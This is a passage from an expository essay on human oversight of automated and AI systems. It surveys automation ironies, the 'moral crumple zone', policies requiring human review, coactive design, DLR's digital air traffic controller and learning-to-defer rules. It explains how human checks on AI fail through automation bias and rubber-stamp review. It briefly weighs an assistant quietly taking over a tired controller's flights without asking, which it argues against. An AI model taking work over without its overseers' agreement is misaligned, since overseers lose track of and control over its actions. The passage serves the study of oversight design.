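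Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". A loan officer who has to approve the verdicts of a model with 400 inputs is in the same position. If a verdict looks odd, it may be wrong, or it may reflect something the officer missed.

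The remaining job is also unpleasant because it is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Her paper reasons mostly from industrial experience and small studies, and experimenters have since tested parts of it, including how well people take over. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. Her argument applies most clearly to takeovers. It is weaker for some kinds of advice, because a radiologist who still reads every scan gets daily practice, whatever the software suggests. But the irony about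 checking applies to any AI that is better at the task than its supervisor, and such systems are much more common now than in 1983.

### Who takes the blame

Accountability looks like the best reason for keeping a person in charge, but the blame can fall unfairly on that person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that the person may become "simply a component", whether or not anyone intended it.

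One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, but the light's designers had made that mistake much easier.

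An accountant who must approve 300 of an agent's payments a day is exposed in the same way. Spending one minute on each payment would take five hours. If one turns out to be fraudulent, the log will show that the accountant approved it. The company may discipline the accountant without changing the workload, so the next accountant is likely to make the same mistake.

Elish drew on a few well-known accidents, which can show how blame shifts to the operator but not how often. Operators don't always take all the blame. Boeing received much of it after the 737 MAX crashes, but that took two crashes and several official investigations. A wrongly refused loan is unlikely to receive that kind of scrutiny.

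### How oversight can excuse a bad tool

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), arguing that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people being able to oversee an algorithm effectively, and Green concluded from research on automation bias and related problems that people mostly can't.

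He then argued that the promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed tools. A government agency can answer worries about an inaccurate or secret algorithm by saying that an official will make the final decision. The agency and its supplier avoid having to fix the tool, and both can blame the official if it causes harm. In 2016, for example, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disregard the score.

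A hypothetical benefits office shows how this can leave people worse off. Suppose its caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims, and a new tool would wrongly refuse 10%. The office would not let the tool run alone. But the supplier promises that a caseworker will review every refusal, and the office buys it. If the reviewers catch one wrong refusal in five, the result is:

wrong refusals after review = 10% × (1 − 0.2) = 8%

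The review has improved on the tool alone, but more people now lose money they are entitled to than before the office bought the tool. To get back to the earlier rate of 6%, the reviewers would have to catch 40% of the tool's wrong refusals.

Green's argument depends partly on what an agency would have done without the promise of oversight. The promise did harm if the agency would otherwise have rejected the tool, but the review helped if the agency would have used the tool anyway. A survey of policies can't show which case is more common. GDPR may create a related incentive to involve a person only nominally. Wilson and colleagues point out that some of its protections apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid them by giving a person even a small part in the process.

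### What the sceptics would do instead

Green wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the tool only with democratic approval. Under this proposal, the benefits office would have to run a trial, and it would discover that its reviewers catch 20% of the wrong refusals when they need to catch 40%. It could then improve the tool or the review, or drop the project.

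This places responsibility on the institution that chooses the system, a conclusion Elish's argument also supports. The accountant with 300 payments has almost no control over the workload, the screens or the software, all of which the institution can change.

For physical systems, Bainbridge made the choice between an automatic and a manual response depend on the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can respond by hand. For failures that unfold in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

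Another option is to let a machine act alone, but only within limits its makers have tested. Directive 3000.09's rule on time and area is a version of this. A benefits office could similarly let software approve straightforward claims but never refuse one. The remaining mistakes would cost the office money, and no claimant would lose a benefit because of the software.

### Replies to the sceptics

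Defenders of human authority can accept most of this evidence and still draw a different conclusion. If oversight fails because people have too little time, practice or information, designers can give them more. The Straits Times offers aviation as an example. Airlines have learned to train pilots in how each automation mode works and can fail, and to encourage them to fly by hand now and then.

Bainbridge spent much of her paper on remedies. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She wanted training to teach general strategies, since nobody can write a procedure for an unforeseen fault. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. Finally, she argued that if a person must check a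 computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. This is probably the best of her remedies for the checking problem, but it gives up some of the speed and accuracy that justified using a computer.

Green doubts that explanations and training will make oversight reliable enough to depend on. But he would accept oversight that an agency has shown to work, so the two sides mainly disagree about who must prove that it works, and what should happen until they do. The sceptics seem right about this, at least where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. Pilots are a favourable example of human oversight because airlines have spent decades on simulators, recurrent training and accident investigation. A council that buys a scoring tool and only tells its staff to use their judgement should not assume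 that they will perform as well as pilots.

A stronger argument for having a person make the final decision is the right to a human judgement, which automation within tested limits can't satisfy. But that right doesn't have to mean that a person approves every case. A benefits office could put its caseworkers in charge of appeals instead of asking them to glance at every refusal. They would have fewer cases, more time for each, and a chance to hear from the claimant, who may have information the software lacks. However, some people who were wrongly refused will never appeal.

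### Objections to the levels themselves

Bainbridge noted that automation can make an operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts. Fitts's list, which designers use to divide the work, doesn't account for this, because it treats each task separately and leaves out how the person will stay skilled and motivated.

In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods extended the criticism to the whole practice of allocating tasks by comparing people with machines. Designers who do this assume that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. Dekker and Woods argued that automation changes the work itself, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. When the hospital gives software the job of spotting sepsis, the nurse also has to check its alerts, explain why she dismissed one, and notice when the software has stopped sending them. No level on the ten-point scale covers these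 new tasks. Dekker and Woods thought designers should spend less effort on deciding who does what and more on how people and machines can work together.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning disputed the practical usefulness of levels of automation, suggesting in 2018 that designers might do better to abandon them altogether. Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine performance but leave people less able to cope when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulations. Their results come from highly trained crews in one industry, so they are stronger evidence that the trade-off is not universal than that it does not exist.

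The levels also leave out many things that affect oversight. Wilson and colleagues list several, including how far the tasks of person and machine overlap, when each contributes, and how much of the same information they have. For example, two programs that suggest a diagnosis are both at level 4, even if one shows its suggestion before the doctor has looked at the scan and the other waits until afterwards. A doctor who has already formed an independent opinion may be more likely to notice the program's mistake.

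A level of automation makes clear what happens if the person does nothing, and a hospital needs to know that before it lets software page a doctor. But the hospital has to watch nurses use the system to learn whether they will have the time and information to object within two minutes.

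## The view that person and machine should be designed as one team

Dekker and Woods's criticism leads to another way of designing, in which engineers work out both who does each task and how person and machine depend on each other. When an airliner has to land early because a passenger is ill, software can compare forty airports in a second, but only the crew know how ill the passenger is. A plan that only assigns the ranking to the software and the choice to the captain leaves out how the crew's knowledge gets into the ranking.

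### Joint cognitive systems and team players

In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that engineers treat a person and a machine as a single unit, a joint cognitive system. They focused less on how good each part is than on whether the pair can keep a process under control when conditions change. What belongs to the unit depends on its purpose. A pilot and an autopilot are enough to hold a plane level, but a diversion also involves an air traffic controller and the airline's ground staff. HSI's concept of total system performance also treats people and machines as one unit.

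Woods later helped work out what a machine would need to be a good team member. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from what people do when they work together. Team members agree, often without saying so, to pursue a shared goal and to warn the others if they are dropping out. They can predict and redirect one another's actions. They also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. In an army exercise, for example, a commander saw an important event appear on the shared display and phoned a staff member to make sure he had noticed it, because the display couldn't show who had seen what.

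Automation often fails these tests. An autopilot that silently corrects for ice on one wing hides the problem in the way Bainbridge warned about, and the pilots take over late and unprepared, in what Klein and colleagues call a "bumpy transfer of control". An alarm doesn't fully solve this, because a fixed threshold will usually trigger it too early or too late. Software that adapts to its user is harder for the user to predict. All this coordination also takes time and effort, so a machine that reports everything is a bad team member too.

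Klein and colleagues conceded that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the agreement that people make with each other. They thought a machine might at best one day join a team as a young child or a novice does. AI agents can now discuss a goal in ordinary language, which was a large part of the difficulty in 2004, but that doesn't ensure that they will report trouble before they fail.

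### Coactive design

The instruction to build a good team player is too vague for engineers to work from. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for turning it into requirements, based on a distinction between hard and soft dependence. In hard dependence, one side can't do a task without the other, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs a person's help with anything heavier. In soft dependence, one side could manage alone but does better with help, as when a robot that usually recognises a coffee mug makes fewer mistakes if a person can correct it.

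The engineers begin by breaking the job into tasks and listing the knowledge, skills and resources that each one takes. For every task, they then consider each arrangement of who performs it and who assists. They rate the performer as able to do the task, able but not fully reliable, able to do only part of it, or unable. They rate the assistant's help as impossible, necessary, useful for reliability, or useful for speed. From the arrangements they decide to support, they derive three kinds of requirement:

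- Observability: what each side must be able to see of the other's state and knowledge.
- Predictability: what each side must be able to expect the other to do.
- Directability: how each side must be able to change what the other does.

A design needs enough of each of these to support the arrangements it offers. Johnson and colleagues don't want designers to maximise them, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

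Here is how such a table might look for a hypothetical AI that proposes diversion airports when a passenger has a suspected heart attack:

| Task | If the AI does it | If the crew do it | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find airports within range | Able. The crew can improve reliability by reporting a fault that burns extra fuel | Able. The AI makes it faster | The crew can see and correct the fuel figure in use |
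| Check weather and runways | Able but not fully reliable, as reports go out of date. The crew can radio the airport | Able. The AI makes it faster | The crew can see the age of each report and mark a runway as closed |
| Judge how urgent the case is | Unable | Able but not fully reliable without a doctor. The AI can't help | The crew can enter their judgement |
| Rank the airports | Able to do only part. The crew's judgement of urgency is necessary | Able but not fully reliable under time pressure. The AI improves reliability | The crew can see the reasons for the order and change the priorities. The AI marks any later change in the order |
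| Choose the airport | Not permitted | Able. The AI can point out something they missed | The AI changes nothing in the flight plan until the captain confirms |

The requirement in the fourth row can affect how soon the passenger gets treatment. Suppose airport A is 20 minutes away and airport B is 35, and the AI ranks A first. The drive to the nearest cardiac unit takes an hour from A but ten minutes from B, so the passenger would reach a unit in about 80 minutes through A and 45 through B. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", the crew can reject A but can't say why, and the next suggestion may be just as far from a hospital. If they can change the priority to time to a cardiac unit, the AI will rank B first.

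The last step of the method is to check how each design choice affects the other rows. If engineers later let the AI enter the chosen route automatically, the crew will no longer type the airport's name, which was one of their chances to catch a mistake. The engineers will then need to add a row for checking the route.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in 2013 in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first automated the grasp with a recorded sequence of movements. This kept failing because the robot couldn't verify its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it. When the team played the sequence one step at a time, the operator could see a failure but could only respond by abandoning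 the attempt. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs, the team used 50 such sequences. Only half ran without intervention, but the team recovered from all eight that failed.

The operators gave 99% of their arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arm. For the other 1% they moved individual joints, and without that option they would have failed three of the five runs. A designer who looked only at frequency of use might have removed the joint controls.

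The team came first of 26 with 52 points out of 60, and the runners-up had 39. This is encouraging, but the contest was not a controlled experiment, and better walking software or better operators may also have helped the team win. The people reporting the result also invented the method.

Another weakness is that the ratings in the table are only as good as the designers' knowledge of the people involved. Boeing could have filled in a table for MCAS and rated pilots as able to recognise a runaway stabiliser, but somebody would still have needed to check that rating by watching pilots try to do it.

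### PRODEC and the fighter pilots

PRODEC, a method associated with the French engineer Guy André Boy, makes that observation part of the design cycle. The name combines "procedural" and "declarative". The procedural part lists the steps of a job in order, as experienced people describe them. The declarative part describes the people and machines that do the job, including their roles, their resources and the conditions in which they can work. In *PRODEC*, Boy (2024) describes the cycle as moving from experts' stories to a prototype, then to human-in-the-loop simulation and back to the design.

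The method relies on distinguishing the task, which is what the procedure prescribes, from the activity, which is what people actually do. On a hospital ward, the task might be to read each alert and then examine the patient, but in practice nurses might glance at the alert and ask a colleague who is already at the bedside. A designer who has only the procedure won't know that the colleague needs to see the alert too.

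*The machine as a partner* describes how a project called MOHICAN used PRODEC to design a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. The researchers interviewed expert pilots and divided their missions into processes such as flying the aircraft and avoiding ground threats. From these they identified 21 functions that a pilot or an assistant might perform. Three fighter pilots then flew five rounds of simulated missions, each about an hour long, with an assistant that took spoken requests. People behind the scenes performed some of the functions that the software couldn't yet handle. After each round, the researchers compared what the pilots had done with the original task descriptions and revised both the descriptions and the assistant.

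The comparison showed that the first version lacked a reminder of the safe altitude and heading, so the researchers added one to the next version. Pilots trusted the assistant with this job when the mission was easy, but their trust fell sharply when it got harder and demanded more attention. A demonstration in calm conditions would not have revealed this drop, which matters because busy pilots need the reminder most. The researchers responded by building an index that estimates the pilot's workload in real time, and its readings largely matched the pilots' heart rates.

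MOHICAN involved only three pilots, so it shows that the method can find problems but not how common they are. The missions became harder from round to round while the assistant was also being revised, so it is difficult to tell how much each revision helped. *The machine as a partner* presents the study as mainly methodological, and the study didn't test whether engineers using another method would have found the same missing reminder.

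### A digital air traffic controller

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tried the team approach in air traffic control, where staff are scarce. In most of Europe, two controllers share each sector of the upper airspace. One gives instructions to pilots and the other coordinates with neighbouring sectors. From April 2022 to March 2026, DLR's LOKI project developed a "digital air traffic controller" called DIRC to work alongside a human one. *LOKI* (Bruder, 2024) describes a user-centred process, with workshops in 2023 and 2024 to compare the design with its requirements.

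*Cost-Effectiveness of the "Digital Air Traffic Controller"* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) lists DIRC's four main functions. DIRC can guide a flight through the sector, which includes changing its altitude and passing it to the next sector. It can find and resolve conflicts, where two aircraft would come too close. It assesses the traffic to judge whether a flight under its control is becoming too complicated for it to handle safely. It also alerts the human controller to events that need immediate action.

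DIRC doesn't need approval for every action, but it can ask the human for help. The arrangement combines delegating routine flights, deferring on difficult ones, and advising about urgent events. The two controllers can also change who does what as traffic changes. Gerdes, Bruder and Jameel (2024) argue in *Situation Awareness and Measurement of Complexity for a Digital Controller* that this requires both to have the same understanding of present and future traffic. Otherwise, two sensible plans can be dangerous together, as when DIRC is about to send a plane through an altitude that the human has just promised to another pilot.

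In simulations, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers took part and handled the traffic safely and efficiently.

Neither account gives the number of controllers, the number of errors or the result for a human pair facing the same traffic. The missing comparison with a human pair matters most, because a sector's declared capacity is a planning limit that two experienced people might also exceed in a simulator, where no lives are at risk. "Up to" also means that 25% was the best result, not the typical one. The figure shows that the arrangement can work at high traffic, but it doesn't measure how much DIRC contributed.

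An earlier DLR experiment had a better comparison but a more modest result. In *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) compared a single controller, who had six support tools, with a normal pair of controllers at two levels of traffic. At 80% of declared capacity, they found no harm to safety, workload or situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next). But they tested only normal conditions, and recommended further tests in abnormal ones. They also assumed that every aircraft could receive basic instructions by data link about as quickly as by voice.

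Those tests are important because DIRC may replace a colleague. Engel and colleagues estimate that European providers could save up to €560 million a year in employment costs if DIRC took over 35% of controllers' work in the upper airspace. Hunger and colleagues point out that a controller working alone has no second person to check for critical situations, and that a lone controller's workload contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen. If DIRC failed at the highest traffic level in the simulation, one person could face 75 flights an hour in a sector where two people now handle 60.

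The project also built an assistant that recommends alternative routes and airports to pilots. *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports that pilots wanted to know why the assistant recommended a course of action and what its limits were. In coactive design, this is called observability. Directability can be harder to provide. DLR (2025) tested a cockpit display that shows pending tasks and whether the pilot or the assistant should take each one. For decisions, however, pilots saw a single recommended solution that they could only accept or reject.

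### Tool or teammate

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it is a mistake to describe software as a teammate. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI* he argues that computers are not people and can't bear responsibility, which stays with the humans who design and use them. He thinks the word "teammate" blurs this and leads designers to imitate people when they could build on what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases. He prefers terms like "supertool", and argues that a design can give people a lot of automation and a lot of control at once. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot and when. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass raised a related doubt in 2007, arguing that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self on which trust in human teams depends.

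Supporters of the team view can reply that they never claimed the machine was an equal. Klein and colleagues compared it to a novice at best, and *The machine as a partner* uses "partner" because it reserves "teammate" for full members of a team. Supporters can add that "tool" is also misleading, because people expect a tool to do nothing until they pick it up. DIRC can change a plane's altitude while the human controller is looking at another part of the screen.

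Shneiderman is right about responsibility. If two aircraft come too close after DIRC and the controller have swapped tasks several times, "the team" can't be held responsible, and the controller may end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Whoever introduces such a system should decide in advance which person or organisation is responsible for each flight. But this is not an argument against the design method, because a supertool for choosing diversion airports would still have to show the age of its weather reports and let the crew change the priorities, so the table would be much the same.

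The choice of metaphor matters more when designers decide how much initiative to give the machine. According to DLR's *LOKI*, the project aims to give people control over the AI, but it is also developing software that detects fatigue and lapses of attention from data such as eye movements. Suppose DIRC detects that a controller is tired. A good colleague might quietly take over six of the controller's flights, while a good tool would leave them until the controller reassigned them. Klein and colleagues' own warning about adaptive software favours the tool here, since a controller who doesn't know which flights have moved has lost track of part of the sector. DIRC could instead offer to take the six flights and wait for the controller to agree, although a tired person may be a poor judge of whether to accept.

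## The view that a calculated rule should choose which cases reach a person

A third view of handoffs is that a calculation should decide which flights go to DIRC and which go to the controller. Because human attention is scarce, supporters of this view want the system to estimate how much a person would add in each case and to send people only the cases where they would add most.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a planner choose which cases an algorithm handles alone, then divide a fixed amount of human effort among the rest to minimise the total loss from mistakes by people and the algorithm. The paper criticises the usual way of deciding whether to automate a task, which is to compare the algorithm's average error with a person's and then automate everything or nothing, because averages hide large differences between cases.

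One study tested a calculated rule for dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the back of the eye that show whether diabetes has damaged the retina. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%, so the usual comparison favours full automation. The best division of the work lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and leaving those to it allowed several doctors to look at each of the harder ones. But the study calculated this result from grades that doctors had already given, so nobody in it worked this way. Breast-screening trials that sort scans by an AI's risk score come closer to real use.

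### Chow's reject rule

The mathematics goes back to 1970, when the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, set out the three costs involved. A right answer usually costs nothing, a wrong answer costs the most, and declining costs something in between. If *p* is the probability that the program's best answer is right, the program should decline when

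(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of declining

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error)

Suppose a benefits office pays £100 to correct a wrong decision and £20 to pass a claim to a caseworker. The program should then decide a claim only if its decision is at least 80% likely to be right, so it approves claims with at least an 80% chance of being valid, refuses those with at most a 20% chance, and passes on the rest. If passing on a claim cost more than £50, even deciding at random would cost less, because errors would then cost £50 per claim on average.

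The program doesn't need exact probabilities to follow this rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a case is above the 80% threshold, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Chow's rule assigns the same fixed penalty to every referral to a person, regardless of the person or the case. It therefore can't account for a caseworker who might judge one kind of claim very well and another very badly.

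### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for referring a case to a person with the mistakes that person is expected to make, and called this learning to defer. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should defer less often on that group.

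The general rule is to send a case to the person when

*L*(person) + *c* < *L*(machine)

*L*(machine) is the machine's expected loss on the case, which is the probability that it gets the case wrong multiplied by the loss the mistake would cause. *L*(person) is the same quantity for the person. Both are averages over cases that resemble this one in the data available to the software, so *L*(person) allows for information the person may have that the software lacks, such as what a claimant said on the phone. *c* is the loss from asking the person, including their time and any harm from the delay.

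Madras and colleagues proved that Chow's rule is a special case, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. In the benefits office, the £20 might be £10 for the caseworker's time plus £10 for a one-in-ten chance of a £100 mistake. The two rules then give the same answers as long as the caseworker's error rate is the same for every claim.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when asking a person carries no penalty and all mistakes are equally serious, the best possible rule defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. They also showed why engineers should train the part that answers together with the part that defers. A simple model trained on claims from both employees and self-employed people may do badly on both. If caseworkers are good at the self-employed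 claims, the model should concentrate on employees and send the rest to the caseworkers, but it can learn to do this only if its training accounts for their strengths.

This is close to the HSI concept of total system performance, and it also requires someone to measure how well people perform. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that standard training for deferral to several experts requires every expert's answer on every example. If ten caseworkers each had to decide 5,000 past claims, they would make 50,000 decisions, which would take 5,000 hours at six minutes each. The paper proposes asking only some of the experts about each example.

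The rule can also accommodate part of the case for human authority. Raghu and colleagues let the planner give the machine's mistakes more weight than a person's, perhaps because the machine's are harder to notice and correct. Even with a very high weight, the machine would still handle some cases if it could identify those on which it makes no errors. A claimant's right to a human decision is harder to express as a weight, so an office that accepts such a right for refusals would have to limit the rule to approvals.

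### A thousand claims

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule's term for the person. An AI decides 1,000 claims and makes 66 errors, 16 on the 800 claims where it reports high confidence and 50 on the 200 where it reports low confidence. A caseworker who decided all 1,000 alone would make 100 errors. The office is considering sending the caseworker the 200 low-confidence claims.

| Who decides | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total |
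|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Caseworker alone, errors spread evenly | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI, deferring the 200 to this caseworker | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Caseworker alone, errors concentrated in hard claims | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| AI, deferring the 200 to this caseworker | 16 | 60 | 76 |

If the caseworker gets 10% of every kind of claim wrong, deferral almost halves the errors, even though the caseworker is worse than the AI overall. With the costs above, the expected loss on a low-confidence claim is £25 if the AI decides it and £20 if the caseworker does, including the £10 for time. On a high-confidence claim, the expected loss is £2 for the AI and £20 for the caseworker, so the AI should keep it.

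If the caseworker finds the same claims hard as the AI does, deferral produces 76 errors, ten more than the AI makes alone. The caseworker's overall error rate is 10% in both versions, so an office that knows only this average can't tell which version applies to it. The second may well be more common, because claims with missing papers or contradictory dates are hard for anyone.

Deferral could still help in the second version if the office looked more closely at the 200 low-confidence claims. Suppose 50 of them depend on a doctor's handwritten letter, and the AI gets 20 of these wrong but the caseworker only five. Deferring just those 50 leaves 51 errors: 16 on the high-confidence claims, 30 on the other low-confidence claims and five by the caseworker. Chow's rule can't select claims by the caseworker's skill, but a system trained to defer could if it had enough past decisions to learn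 from.

### Wrong confidence and unfamiliar cases

Everything so far assumes that the program's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is inappropriate when the program estimates its confidence from data, as real programs do. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer. The office might, for example, require 75% confidence to approve a claim but 90% to refuse one.

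The same confidence score from a language model often corresponds to different levels of accuracy on different subjects. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on two collections of maths problems but nearly useless on medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68% when all 20 answers matched.

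In the claims example, suppose the AI still makes 66 errors, but 20 of the 50 that had low confidence now have high confidence. Deferring the 200 low-confidence claims to the caseworker who errs evenly then leaves 36 errors by the AI and 20 by the caseworker. The total falls from 66 to 56, which saves £1,000, but the caseworker's time costs £2,000.

Unfamiliar cases cause a different problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a case resembles several kinds of training example, from novelty, where it resembles none. If the government introduces a new benefit, the software may classify the first claims for it as refusals with high confidence. Engineers can add a separate filter that compares each claim with the training data and sends the least similar ones to a person before the program classifies them. This filter can't catch the program's mistakes on familiar-looking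 claims, so the office would need both checks.

The estimates of human performance can also go out of date. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) acknowledges that its method, like much of the field, assumes experts behave the same way in deployment as in the training data. It also used simulated experts instead of records of real people. A benefits office that loses its two most experienced caseworkers may need to re-estimate the whole rule.

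### Busy and tired reviewers

The burden of asking a person depends on how many other cases are waiting. If the caseworkers in the favourable version of the example can read only 100 of the 200 claims, and the office picks those 100 at random, the errors rise from 36 to 51. The office would do better to pick the claims with the largest gap between the two expected losses. It could also hire more caseworkers, but staffing requirements are outside the rule's scope.

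Saketos and colleagues included the queue in their rule by assigning a penalty to sending a question to an expert that covers both the expert's time and all the extra waiting it causes for later questions. They set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for the expert's time, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question, and they assumed that an expert finished a question in about one round in three. If waiting were ignored, asking the expert would be worthwhile whenever the model was less than 75% likely to be right. Counting the waiting lowers that threshold to at most about 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows.

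They also addressed the problem that the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to an expert. A few lucky answers early on can make the model look reliable at some confidence level. The system then stops sending those questions to experts, so it never corrects its estimate. Their method therefore assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence until more expert answers arrive. In simulations of 100,000 questions, a system that treated the model's agreement score as its accuracy did reasonably well on maths, but on the medical questions its avoidable losses were 20 to 65 times those of the best version of the new method.

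The simulated experts always give the right answer, which makes deferral look better than it would with real people. The simulations are therefore more useful for showing how a queue should change the rule than for predicting what an office would save.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) considers a system that must learn the abilities of the people and programs it assigns work to, each of which has its own long-run limit on work. Separate limits are more realistic than a single budget for the whole system, which could be met by sending everything to one cheap, capable performer, even a caseworker with only seven hours a day.

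People also get tired, and Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that nearly all methods treat a person's accuracy as constant. They simulated people whose accuracy rises over the first few cases and then falls as the cases mount up. On one set of everyday images, the simulated person started at 70–90% accuracy, peaked at 80–100% and could sink to 40–50%, while the AI stayed at about 65%. A system that tracked the person's workload could send hard images to the person early and leave more for the AI later. It was more accurate than the older methods on all four image collections, whatever share of the work the AI did.

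The simulated person's chance of error depended only on how many images had come before, not on how hard the image was. This is the favourable version of the claims example, in which a person's mistakes aren't concentrated in the cases that are hard for the AI. The study is a good argument for taking workload into account, but a trial with real people could show a smaller benefit or none.

### How people judge the cases they are sent

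Designers usually take a person's error rate from ordinary work, where easy and hard cases are mixed. A caseworker who sees only doubtful claims may get slower or more suspicious, in line with Bainbridge's warning about losing the easy parts of a job. The message that comes with a deferred case can also affect the decision. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found in a wildlife conservation task that telling people the AI had deferred, and telling them what it had predicted, each separately affected their accuracy.

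In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians judged three cases unaided and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition. For 125 of the clinicians, the AI showed all its scores. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians had first confirmed they understood that a withheld score didn't mean the patient was healthy.

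On the conditions that the AI got wrong, unaided clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong scores. Withholding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who read that the model deferred to them missed significantly more needed treatments than they had when unaided, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps, when they saw a confident score for one condition and none for another, they took the missing score as a hint that the second condition was absent.

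The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness or practice may account for some of the difference. But the deferral was far better than any real system could manage, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong score and only a few right ones. The missed treatments are especially concerning because Jabbour and colleagues think undertreating this condition may do more harm than overtreating it.

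If the caseworker's error rate rises from 10% on ordinary claims to 20% on those marked as deferred, the claims office ends up with 56 errors instead of 36. At £10 a review, deferral would then cost more than it saved. The office can find out whether this happens only by measuring caseworkers' error rate on deferred claims, with the real message on the screen.

### Agents that decide when to ask

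An AI agent built on a language model often decides for itself whether to defer to a person. Each time it sends a payment or answers a customer, it has in effect decided not to ask anyone. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studied this choice in eight models from four families. Each model predicted recorded human decisions or behaviour, such as whether a lender approved an application or a guest kept a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or pass the case to a person. Chow's rule gives the best threshold for this choice. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

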